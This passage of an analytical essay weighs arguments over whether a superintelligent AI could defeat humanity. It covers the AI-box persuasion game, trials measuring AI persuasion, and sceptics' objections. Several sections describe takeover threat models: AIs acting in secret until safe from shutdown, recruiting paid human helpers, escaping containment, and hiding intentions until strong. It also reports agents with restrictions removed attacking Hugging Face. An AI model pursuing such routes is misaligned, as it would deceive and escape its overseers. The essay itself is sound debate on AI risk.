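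Amodei nonetheless complains that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people warning about such things became the most prominent, using "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this caused a backlash that left the subject politically deadlocked. He objects partly to their tone, since he believes in the danger himself, and his own essay opens with a scene from the film *Contact* and takes a section title from the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But he also rejects the claim that catastrophe is inevitable or can be shown to be probable from first principles. He thinks the possibility that an AI could be intelligent, persistent and hard to control is enough reason for concern, and writes that "we don't need a specific narrow story for how it happens".

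Amodei's geniuses are still cleverer than any of their opponents. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, a forum essay, argues that an AI would not need even that advantage, or have to "hack physics", because making slightly but consistently better decisions than people would be enough. Its example is a team video game with ratings from 0 to about 14,000. By the essay's rough estimate, every 1,500 points triples a player's odds of winning, so a player rated 14,000, eight such steps above an ordinary 2,000, would have odds of 3^8, or 6,561, to one.

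A player eight steps ahead is hardly "slightly" better, but small advantages do add up. Suppose that an AI competes with people in 1,001 separate contests, such as trades, lawsuits and contracts, and has a 55 per cent chance of winning each. Its chance of winning more than half of them is above 99.9 per cent. (These figures are invented, like those that follow.)

This works only if the AI can lose 450 times and keep going, and a secret plan may not survive one failure. If an AI has to take a hundred steps in secret, with a 99 per cent chance of going unnoticed at each, its chance of going unnoticed throughout is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. A small advantage therefore helps an AI a great deal if it competes openly and legally, and much less if it has to stay hidden until it is safe from shutdown. Karnofsky's AIs do some things openly and others in secret.

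### Talking to a gatekeeper

Nearly all of these plans need human help at some stage, so their success depends a lot on how well a machine can persuade people. Persuasion is also the easiest of the known means to test.

The best-known early attempt was a game. Yudkowsky had been telling people that keeping a superhuman AI on a sealed computer would be useless, because it would persuade someone to let it out. They often replied that they could just say no. In 2002 he offered to play the AI against them in a private text chat. The other player, the gatekeeper, would win $10 by keeping him in for at least two hours.

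After two games, Yudkowsky wrote down the rules. The person playing the AI may lie, but may not offer the gatekeeper any real money or favours. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" does not count, since the release has to be voluntary. Gatekeepers must keep talking until the time is up, but they may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and may drop out of character. If a gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and both must treat the cure as real. Neither player may reveal anything but the result unless both agree.

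Yudkowsky won both of the 2002 games, against Nathan Russell for $10 and David McFadzean for $20. *Shut up and do the impossible!* reports three more, which he agreed to play after people began offering stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. His only hint about his method was that there was "no super-clever special trick".

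Critics give these results little weight mainly because the transcripts are secret. Yudkowsky defended the secrecy by arguing that anyone who read a transcript would say they would not have fallen for that particular argument. He may well be right, but without the transcripts nobody can check whether the gatekeepers gave in to something that would work on a real guard. They might instead have given in out of curiosity, or to help make a point about AI safety.

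The money at stake also matters. The gatekeeper who lost the third game later wrote that he had set out not to care about the money, and that he doubted Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real outside reason to win. Others answered that a large bet distorts the game the other way, because it gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse that is unrelated to whether releasing the AI is a good idea. Critics also pointed out that no competent organisation would leave the decision to one person alone in a chat room. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

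Even so, if the games were honest, a couple of wins are a fair answer to the claim that nobody could ever talk a determined person into letting an AI out. They don't show how often it would work. The original question is also somewhat less urgent now that companies routinely connect their AIs to the internet and customers give those AIs their account passwords.

### Measuring persuasion

Researchers have since run much larger experiments in the open. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 AI models on 76,977 British adults, across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model, and the researchers compared them with people who had not had a persuasive conversation. The most persuasive model moved opinion by nearly 12 points. The researchers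 estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. A month after talking to one of the models, people retained 36 to 42 per cent of the shift.

Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing used for training added about 1.6 points. At that rate, doubling the 10.6-point effect of the leading models through size alone would take nearly five million times as much computing. Changes in training had a larger effect. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points.

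*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found, in an experiment with 5,267 people, that a chatbot was no more persuasive than a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. The advertisement did slightly better on one of two measures. Advertisements and conversations differ too much for this result to settle whether AI can outperform a person at the same task.

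Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested that directly, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They compared AI models with human persuaders who also typed, and offered the best-prepared humans prizes of up to £1,000. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and were paid for eight hours of research. Of these debaters, 43 came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

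| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | about 10 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

None of the 275 human persuaders did better than the AI's average, once the researchers had allowed for chance. Among listeners who first opposed the statement, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

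The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It produced replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits cut the number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how far opinions moved, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

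When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. An AI could not rely on such short-lived persuasion if it needed an ally to keep a secret for years, but it could if it only needed somebody to open a door that afternoon.

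Changing what people do is also different from changing what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points, but its effects on attitudes did not predict its effects on behaviour. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any of it to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. The researchers found no effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

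### Is a mind an unsecured system?

Yudkowsky's claim about human minds goes much further than the results of these trials. In the last round of his quiz show, Soberskeptic insists that people are ornery and can refuse to be persuaded. Oldhand replies that a superintelligence would not have to win an argument with him. It would examine his brain as a security expert examines a computer, as a system of parts, and search for a sequence of inputs that would produce the behaviour it wanted. Nobody has ever had a secure mind, if that means one that never accepts an invalid argument or passes on a bad idea. Oldhand adds that Soberskeptic's confidence is a weakness, because a man who believes that no words can harm him will see no reason to stop listening.

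Minds are not secure in that sense. People fall for confidence tricks, join cults and hand over their savings. But someone who finds a flaw in a mind can't necessarily take control of it. A computer carries out whatever instructions an intruder manages to load, whereas a person who has come to believe something false still has other beliefs, habits and friends, and may change their mind overnight. An intruder can also practise on an identical computer as often as necessary, which is impossible with a particular person's brain. An AI that talks to hundreds of millions of people could still learn a lot about what tends to work on people in general.

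The 2025 trials included a crude version of the search that Yudkowsky has in mind. The researchers trained a second AI on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. The system then produced at least twelve replies at every turn and sent the most promising one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported in *Science* that this added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of the freely available models and 0.6 to the 9.8-point effect of the leading commercial ones. Telling the AI about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average. Instructions to use techniques from psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, worked less well than instructions to supply facts. David Rand, a senior author of the study, said in remarks that AIhub published that the models persuade "by providing many factual claims that support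 their side".

So the systems in these trials persuaded people as a well-read, tireless debater would, and there is no sign that they had found hidden weaknesses in individual minds. The most that anyone gave up as a result was part of a pound. That is far from getting a guard to release an AI he has resolved to keep locked up, or getting a scientist to help kill people.

The trials can't disprove the stronger claim, however. The conversations were between strangers and usually lasted about ten or fifteen minutes, and no ethics committee would approve a six-month test of what an AI could talk someone into. Choosing among twelve replies is a tiny search compared with the one Oldhand describes, and no model in these trials was a superintelligence. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues mention theories that put a hard limit on how far anyone can be persuaded, but their experiments did not find where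 such a limit would lie. Someone who already thinks that minds can be hacked could accept all of these results. But the results should at least reduce confidence that present methods are leading to that kind of hacking, since more computing and more personal information made so little difference.

Karnofsky's scenario requires much less. His AIs only have to find some people who will rent a server or buy a building, and money alone would persuade many of them. An AI that can win over only one person in a thousand could still gather a thousand helpers by approaching a million people. But any of the 999,000 who refuse might report it, so this kind of recruitment is safest when the request looks innocent.

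### The price of familiar means

Karnofsky and Amodei leave out exotic technology, so they avoid the complaint that the danger depends on machines nobody has built. They also rely on quantities that people can measure as the years pass, such as how many copies of an AI a data centre can run, how much AIs can earn and how well they persuade. People can't check a claim about undiscovered physics in this way.

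Karnofsky's argument still involves some new technology. His AIs research advanced weapons and build robot factories once they have a headquarters, and his main scenario begins in a world where companies already run hundreds of millions of AIs. He has replaced an assumption about what physics allows with one about how people will choose to use AI. The new assumption is easier to believe, but people could choose differently.

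A weakness of the argument is that defenders can prepare for means they know about. Cloud companies can check who is renting large amounts of computing power, banks already look for money with no clear origin, and an organisation can require two people to approve anything dangerous. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that an AI may be unable to reach the people it wants to persuade if platforms make users prove who they are. Their results also suggest a simple precaution for an AI that talks to people in sensitive jobs: limit it to about fifty words every minute and a half. That would have removed the AI's advantage over the best debaters, though it would also make the AI much less useful.

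Karnofsky and Amodei therefore claim less than Yudkowsky and Soares. Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat humanity, and Amodei thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively. Amodei proposes training AIs to have good character, developing ways to inspect their inner workings, monitoring them in use, and passing laws that make companies disclose what they find. Someone who expected an attack by an unknown physical effect would have less reason to be reassured by these defences.

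Karnofsky tries to keep some of the stronger claim. He warns against relying on any particular way of stopping the AIs, such as shutting down servers, because such a large population would probably find a way round it. This is the argument from many routes again, and it has the same weakness if a single measure, such as early detection, would stop most of those routes. People would also have to prepare before the AIs are numerous, while the AIs are making money for the companies that run them. Amodei expects competition between those companies to make this harder, and he worries most about the least responsible of them.

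## The case that such scenarios are speculation

Many sceptics argue only that nobody has given a good reason to think a superintelligence would win, and that governments should not act on a guess. This argument does not require them to show that a superintelligence would lose.

### Could anything count against the claim?

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes unfalsifiable claims, meaning claims that no observation could count against. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about the weaker systems that come before superintelligence, and they find no such theory in the book. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists. They compare the book's method to theology because it reasons at length about ideal beings that nobody has observed.

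One of their examples is a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies could be a plot to poison everyone, and many motives would fit the facts, but nobody should believe in the plot without specific evidence. The example, like most of their essay, is about an AI's goals, which are taken for granted in the present dispute, but the charge of speculation applies at least as well to unforeseen routes of attack.

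The claim that an AI "would find a way you cannot imagine" seems to fit very different results. If a company explains how it would block every route that anyone has proposed, a believer can reply that the AI would use another. If an AI tries to break out and fails, the believer can say that it was not intelligent enough, and if no AI ever tries, that the clever ones are waiting. The same claim could be made about any opponent, however weak. An amateur might beat Kasparov with a move that nobody had thought of, but we don't expect it, because we have evidence about how well amateurs play. The claim therefore gives us no reason to expect an AI to win without separate evidence that superior ability wins contests of this kind.

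One reader of Mechanize's essay replied that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical, because there are reasons to think that the dangerous behaviour will not appear until systems are very capable. The reader thought it silly to answer such an argument by saying that there is no empirical evidence. The reader is right about the form of the argument, since a valid argument from true premises needs no experiment to confirm its conclusion. But logic cannot establish the argument's factual premises, such as the claims that the world contains many unknown ways to defeat people and that a superintelligence could find and use one in time.

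Defenders also say that an end can be easier to predict than the steps towards it, as in chess. That is often so, but people who can predict an end can usually predict something about the way there as well. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where telescopes will find it next month. If greater ability reliably uncovers routes that lesser minds miss, it should already be doing so on a small scale, and each of these observations would count against the argument:

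- Stronger attackers stop finding new flaws in mature systems. Several generations of ever more capable AIs search a well-studied program or device and find nothing that earlier searches missed.
- Capable AIs stop surprising experts. Every plan that works is one the experts had already listed.
- A single defence goes on stopping a whole class of attacks as the attackers improve. For example, a simple monitor catches strong AIs as often as weak ones.
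- Greater ability stops paying off outside tests. AIs keep getting better at mathematics and programming, but no better at getting their way against people who are trying to stop them.

None of these would refute the argument, because a superintelligence might still manage what lesser systems could not. They should lower a reasonable person's confidence, though. Suppose someone is 60 per cent sure that stronger minds will keep finding new routes. If so, they give a 90 per cent chance that the next generation of AIs will find serious new flaws in some well-studied system, and if not, a 50 per cent chance. (The figures are invented.) If the AIs do find such flaws, Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, raises this person's confidence to

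(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.73, or 73 per cent.

If the AIs find none, the same rule lowers it to

(0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.23, or 23 per cent.

Anyone who counts each new flaw as evidence for their view must therefore become somewhat less confident when a good search finds none. Mechanize's charge is fair against anyone whose confidence would not fall whatever happened.

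The sceptics' claim that people would find some way to stop a superintelligence is also hard to test. It fits everything that has happened so far, since nobody has ever faced one. A claim that is hard to test may still be true. The charge of unfalsifiability is therefore a good reason to doubt Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty, but a much weaker reason to dismiss the possibility they describe.

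### Intelligence and power

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The person he was talking to asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Patel adds that Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived by that definition. If intelligence means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are clearly not the most intelligent.

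Patel thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, although having many inventors like him helped Britain build an empire.

The Trevithick example is less reassuring than it first seems, because a large population of co-operating AIs would be more like Britain than like Trevithick. One of Patel's readers made a similar point. Among people, a physicist's knowledge and a politician's feel for others usually belong to different individuals, who then have to agree on a plan. Thousands of near-identical AIs could have both, along with a common goal. Patel himself expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means, rather than one AI to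 outthink the world, but people could lose that way too.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the objection furthest. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under their control. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform society over decades, as those did. They argue that people's power comes more from their tools than from their biology, so an AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them. They doubt that an AI could be more intelligent than such people in any useful sense, and they call the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

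Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject an assumption that the two sides usually share, but someone who accepts it can still take their point about power. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describes a long causal chain between a new AI ability and its effects on society. Companies have to turn the ability into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws may have to change. Many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it could not remove them by redesigning itself. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. The original essay describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in its developer's own checks but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals (quoted in the AI Futures Project's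 *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*).

These obstacles mostly slow down AIs that people are deciding whether to adopt. A hospital can refuse to buy a bad tool, but an AI that broke into the hospital's computers would not need its approval. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their arguments about the economy and about safety do not overlap much. Slow adoption by hospitals does not support their main claim about safety, which is that people can control an AI without first giving it the right goals, and that this does not seem particularly hard.

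Others dispute the word "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a transformation can be slow and still be unlike any earlier one. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* asks whether the advanced AI that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves foresee is "crazy, weird, futuristic, sci-fi technology".

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in Reason, traces the confusion between intelligence and power to how Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence. They define it as the work of predicting and steering the world. Anything intelligent in this sense acts on the world by definition, so the review accuses them of assuming what they needed to prove. An economist can understand markets without directing them. A weather model that could run experiments would make better forecasts, but it still could not control the weather.

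The reviewer adds that economies and ecosystems are computationally irreducible, meaning there is no shortcut to working out what they will do. A superintelligence that tried to steer civilisation would face the same uncertainty as human planners. But people often control things they cannot predict. A cyclist cannot predict the bicycle's next wobble, but stays upright by correcting each one quickly. An AI that reacted much faster than people might likewise manage without long forecasts. Wrecking a system also takes less foresight than running one. The reviewer's point is stronger for any stage of a takeover at which the AI has to keep things working. Until it had its own power stations and chip factories, it would depend on the human economy, and an accidental collapse would hurt it as well.

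### Is there a before and an after?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that engineers can test their ideas on AIs too weak to kill everyone, but will have only one try at making them work on AIs that could. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) attributes a similar belief to the wider school that expects catastrophe. In that school's view, people will never regain control if anyone switches on a superintelligence before solving this problem.

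Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu question why there should be a sharp line between an agent with no power and one that could easily take over the world. They see a wide range between the two and place Microsoft somewhere in the middle, since nobody could simply switch it off but it could not wipe out humanity either. They expect AIs to pass through this range too, resisting control in some circumstances and failing in others, while people watch and correct the problems. They say this has already worked with OpenAI's models, which became far easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

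If they are right, moderately capable AIs would discover some of the unknown routes of attack first, use them clumsily and get caught. By the time a superintelligence existed, defenders would have had years of practice.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer a related objection with a story about people who try to enslave young dragons. It matters little whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly, because once grown they will all look at each other, nod, and roast their owners. Mechanize's founders reply that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would help. The story does illustrate that a gradual change can cross a threshold. Lake ice thins a little each day in spring, until one day it will not bear a skater. But thinning ice also creaks, and a sensible skater gets off when it does. The disagreement is over whether AIs would give any warning, and whether people would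 heed it.

An AI that intends to win has a reason to give no warning. Karnofsky expected hostile AIs to behave well until they were strong enough to succeed. People would then see and correct only the failures of careless AIs, and the patient ones might learn from those failures. But an AI can't be sure how strong it is. If many different systems reach intermediate strength, some of them should overestimate themselves and act too soon. People would get no warning only if every one of these systems waited, which is a lot to assume.

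Kraus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect such a clean break. In their online supplement, they compare relying on tests of weaker AIs to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed tests on Earth. Kraus guesses that they expect a sudden jump in ability, like the one that took human intelligence past that of chimpanzees once our brains had grown several times larger. He thinks such a jump is far from certain, and that without it a step-by-step approach could keep working.

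Kraus also complains that the world barely reacts to Sable, the AI in the book's story. Its makers do no real safety testing, and intelligence agencies that notice its cyberattacks blame human hackers. A plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the public may become alarmed, but say that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus replies that such a sweeping statement would need a book of its own.

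Even willing defenders need time to learn. If, to use figures that are also invented, they took a year to understand and correct the failures of one generation of AI, and a new generation arrived every four months, they would always be about three generations behind. Mechanize's argument therefore holds only if progress is slow as well as gradual, at least relative to how fast people can respond.

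### Attention to present harms

In September 2026, several Anthropic employees wrote online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. The computer scientist Cal Newport replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence. He argued that trying to build one is still dangerous, because people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do along the way.

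Newport's example is an incident from that summer involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He says OpenAI wanted to do well on a hacking test, so it gave AI agents dangerous extra features, removed restrictions and ran them in a poorly isolated environment, and attacks on Hugging Face followed. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping one will avoid crashing long enough to win a contest. He expects more "cyber mayhem" of this sort, but he doesn't expect extinction.

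The older form of the objection is about public attention. *AI Risks* (2023) warned that quarrels between factions could lead lawmakers and the public to miss the real consequences of their decisions. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* criticises people who treat existing problems as short-term issues that matter little beside extinction. A writer for the technology publisher O'Reilly thinks the real harm comes from bias and poor data, and that the apocalyptic risks have more to do with science fiction. In *Big AI to humanity* (2026), Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who is suing several AI companies, calls the habit of imagining such catastrophes the "Skynet fallacy". He argues that these scenarios are mainly a vessel for fear and do not point to any realistic change in policy. He nonetheless said that one step of the scenario he was criticising, in which AIs hack their way out of their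 containers, was plausible and already happening.

This objection is about the effects of a belief, so it cannot show that the belief is false. A flood warning may distract a town from fixing its potholes, but that isn't evidence that the river won't flood.

Whether the distraction happens is a factual question, and Newport's evidence is one incident and conversations with people connected to the companies. He allows that OpenAI may also have wanted an impressive result before selling shares to the public. His example also concerns people racing to build a superintelligence, whom Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop. Newport, who has begun to call for intervention, wants to restrain the same companies. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* suggests that dismissing the subject also has a downside, arguing that the political left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI and has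 left the debate to the right.

Some precautions guard against both sets of dangers. Better containment of OpenAI's agents, for example, would have been a good idea whatever one thinks about extinction. The objection matters most where the two call for opposite policies. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology, whose usual harms include inequality. If only a few approved organisations may run powerful AI, they gain a great deal of power over everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban the research worldwide and destroy rogue data centres, by airstrike if necessary. Reason's reviewer has a similar fear about their plan and calls it "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". A person who thinks extinction is likely could accept those harms, so this part of the disagreement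 depends on how likely extinction is.

### Where AI has overtaken the sceptics

Some sceptical arguments rely on claims about what AI cannot do that are now out of date. Reason's reviewer wrote that language models "have no ability to act in the world", and that the parts of AI agents that set goals and plan were traditional, readable software. Companies now train the models themselves to plan and use tools, and the Hugging Face attacks are an example of what such agents can do.

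Newport believes that making language models bigger will not be nearly enough to produce a superintelligence. One of his readers replied that the leading models scored no more than 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult test of reasoning without language, in early 2026 and had solved it by September. Newport may still be right that the models lack something, but it is now harder to identify what they lack.

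In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction looks less safe after the persuasion trials of 2026, in which AI outdid champion debaters at changing opinions and professional canvassers at raising small donations. But the donations were only a few pence, so the prediction may still hold where people have more to lose.

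Their main thesis does not depend on AI being weak. They wrote that a new breakthrough should not make anyone doubt it, because they expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its abilities advance rapidly. Although this sounds a little like the unfalsifiability that sceptics complain of in others, they did say that AI that automates AI research would make them more likely to be wrong.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They still hold that the speed at which people and organisations change will determine the pace of that transformation, and they want societies to prepare to withstand harm as well as trying to make AIs safe. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has improved fast, and on open-ended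 ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the results. Defeating humanity would be an open-ended task, so this gap is better evidence for the sceptics than any list of things that AI cannot yet do, though the gap could close, as others have.

The AI progress of 2026 does not affect the objection that these scenarios are unfalsifiable, because that objection never depended on what AI could do. It does weaken the argument from gradual development, because faster progress leaves defenders less time to learn.

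Kraus considers the question still open. He thinks Yudkowsky was premature in telling the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5 per cent chance of dying because of AI. He thinks sceptics would be equally premature to claim they have won the argument, because nobody yet knows whether a hostile AI would succeed, and even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

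## Does sounding like science fiction count against a claim?

Pinker expected his readers to find the extinction passage in *AI 2027* absurd on sight, and many probably did. How much that reaction counts against the passage depends on what causes it and on how reliable the same reaction was when people met earlier technologies.

### Why some machines look like magic

People tend to judge a machine's plausibility by how much it resembles machines they already know. In *Hazards of Prophecy*, the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke (1962) divided modern inventions by whether Archimedes could have understood them. Archimedes would marvel at the workmanship of a helicopter or a diesel engine, but he would soon see how it worked. He would not understand a television or a nuclear reactor, because he had no concept of electron beams or of splitting atoms. Clarke thought the difference had little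 to do with complexity, since the early atomic bomb is in principle one of the simplest devices but would be among the hardest to explain to Archimedes.

Clarke's third law is that "any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic." It first appeared in a letter to the journal *Science* in 1968, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws*. The law describes a limit on what an observer can recognise. Archimedes could not have told a nuclear reactor from a conjuring trick, or a working reactor from a fraudulent one, so looking like magic does not count for or against a machine.

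Clarke blamed two faults for wrong predictions that something is impossible. In a failure of nerve, people have the relevant facts but refuse to accept what follows from them. The astronomer Simon Newcomb claimed to prove that flight was impossible when the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. In a failure of imagination, people reason correctly from the known facts but do not allow for a vital one that is still undiscovered. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that nobody could ever learn what the stars are made of. Within fifty years of his death, astronomers were routinely doing so with the spectroscope, which identifies chemical elements from the colours in their light. Clarke thought nobody could have imagined the spectroscope, so he did not blame Comte for failing to.

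Defenders of the AI argument can show a sceptic's failure of nerve by going through the premises and asking which one the sceptic rejects. They cannot show a failure of imagination this way, because nobody yet has the fact the sceptic is missing. "You lack imagination" is therefore a poor argument, since a person selling a perpetual-motion machine could use it just as well.

### The atomic bomb

Clarke imagined telling a scientist of about 1890 that two pieces of a certain metal are harmless apart, but suddenly release as much energy as burning ten thousand tons of coal when brought together. The scientist would call this magic, because energy has to come from somewhere, such as a chemical reaction, a battery or a coiled spring, and the claimed amount was over a million times what the most powerful chemical reaction could supply. The scientist's only mistake would have been to assume that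 all sources of energy were already known.

H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel, *The World Set Free*, in 1914. According to the Nuclear Museum, they are used in a fictional world war set in 1956, in which England and France fight Germany and Austria. Unlike real atomic bombs, Wells's go on exploding like small volcanoes. But he had a character solve the problem of releasing atomic energy as early as 1933.

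In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". Clarke made this a leading example of failed imagination. The physics blog Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) defends Rutherford because he was discussing the use of an accelerator to fire protons at atoms. A single collision could release more energy than the proton brought, but on average the method was hopeless, and it still is. The historian John Jenkin, whose work the blog reports, argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might do better and played down the prospect because he dreaded a new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes him as afraid that people would release the energy before they had learned to live in peace. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford's famous remark does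 not show that he failed to see the technology coming.

The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a London newspaper. He thought of a nuclear chain reaction while crossing a street and mulling the speech over. Neutrons carry no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them. If one neutron could split an atom and release two neutrons, those could split two more atoms and release four, and so on. Eighty doublings give more than 10^24, about the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

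Wells's novel gave Szilard no reason to think a chain reaction was possible, but it made him think about the consequences. The Nuclear Museum writes that the book gave him a fascination with atomic energy, while the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* reports that he thought of it as mere fiction and did not count it as an inspiration. Szilard's own recollections are compatible with both accounts. He read the book in 1932 without asking whether such things could happen, but when he applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934, he knew from Wells what it might lead to, and he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

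Other physicists were unenthusiastic. Patrick Blackett told Szilard he would have no luck in England with "such fantastic ideas". The Nuclear Secrecy Blog's close reading of the patent suggests that doubt was reasonable. Szilard knew of no element that would behave as he needed. His worked example passed neutrons back and forth between carbon and beryllium, and it required pairs of neutrons stuck together, which nobody had observed. Even if it had worked, each round would have released about a hundredth of the energy of splitting a uranium atom, and the reaction would not have multiplied. He also hoped that beryllium might give out two neutrons for each one it absorbed, but that reaction uses up energy.

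At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin found that uranium atoms split. Szilard understood at once what this meant because he had spent five years thinking about what to do with such an element. His idea still sounded fantastic after the discovery, but the evidence for it had changed completely.

Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy. But the idea that two inert lumps, brought together, could destroy a city seems absurd without relativity, particle physics and the mathematics of branching processes. Leahy's long experience of ordinary explosives may have made him more confident than a layman would have been.

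Nielsen adds an invented example of a planet where nobody has seen a fire, because its carbon dioxide atmosphere smothers ordinary flames. If the planet's sand were magnesium grains with a thin protective coating, a hot enough spark could start a fire that took oxygen from the carbon dioxide and spread across the planet. The inhabitants would find this suggestion ridiculous until they had learned a lot of chemistry. Nielsen concludes that Earth could hold similar dangers that we don't suspect, and he leaves open whether it does. The example seems to support no more than that, since he chose the planet's chemistry to make such a fire possible.

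### Films as evidence

Yudkowsky complains in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that more than half the time he brings up advanced AI, the first thing he hears about is *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. People reason from these stories as if they were history, even though hardly anyone believes they are forecasts. When someone says "suppose we build a very smart AI", for example, someone else objects that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*.

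An observation is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The makers of *The Terminator* had no information about what a superintelligence would do, so they would have made the same film whether such machines were going to be deadly, harmless or impossible. The film is therefore not evidence for or against an AI catastrophe, and a sceptic who says "that's just *The Terminator*" has not yet given a reason to doubt that one will happen.

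Stories also distort in ways that forecasts need not. Nick Bostrom, whom Yudkowsky quotes, asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without being replaced. That might be more probable than a heroic victory over robot soldiers, but it would be dull to watch. A novelist also has to choose specific details and cannot write "I don't know". Yudkowsky parodies a story that states its uncertainty, with a hero who carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability and an iron crowbar with 20 per cent. Each detail an author chooses makes the story less likely to come true as told.

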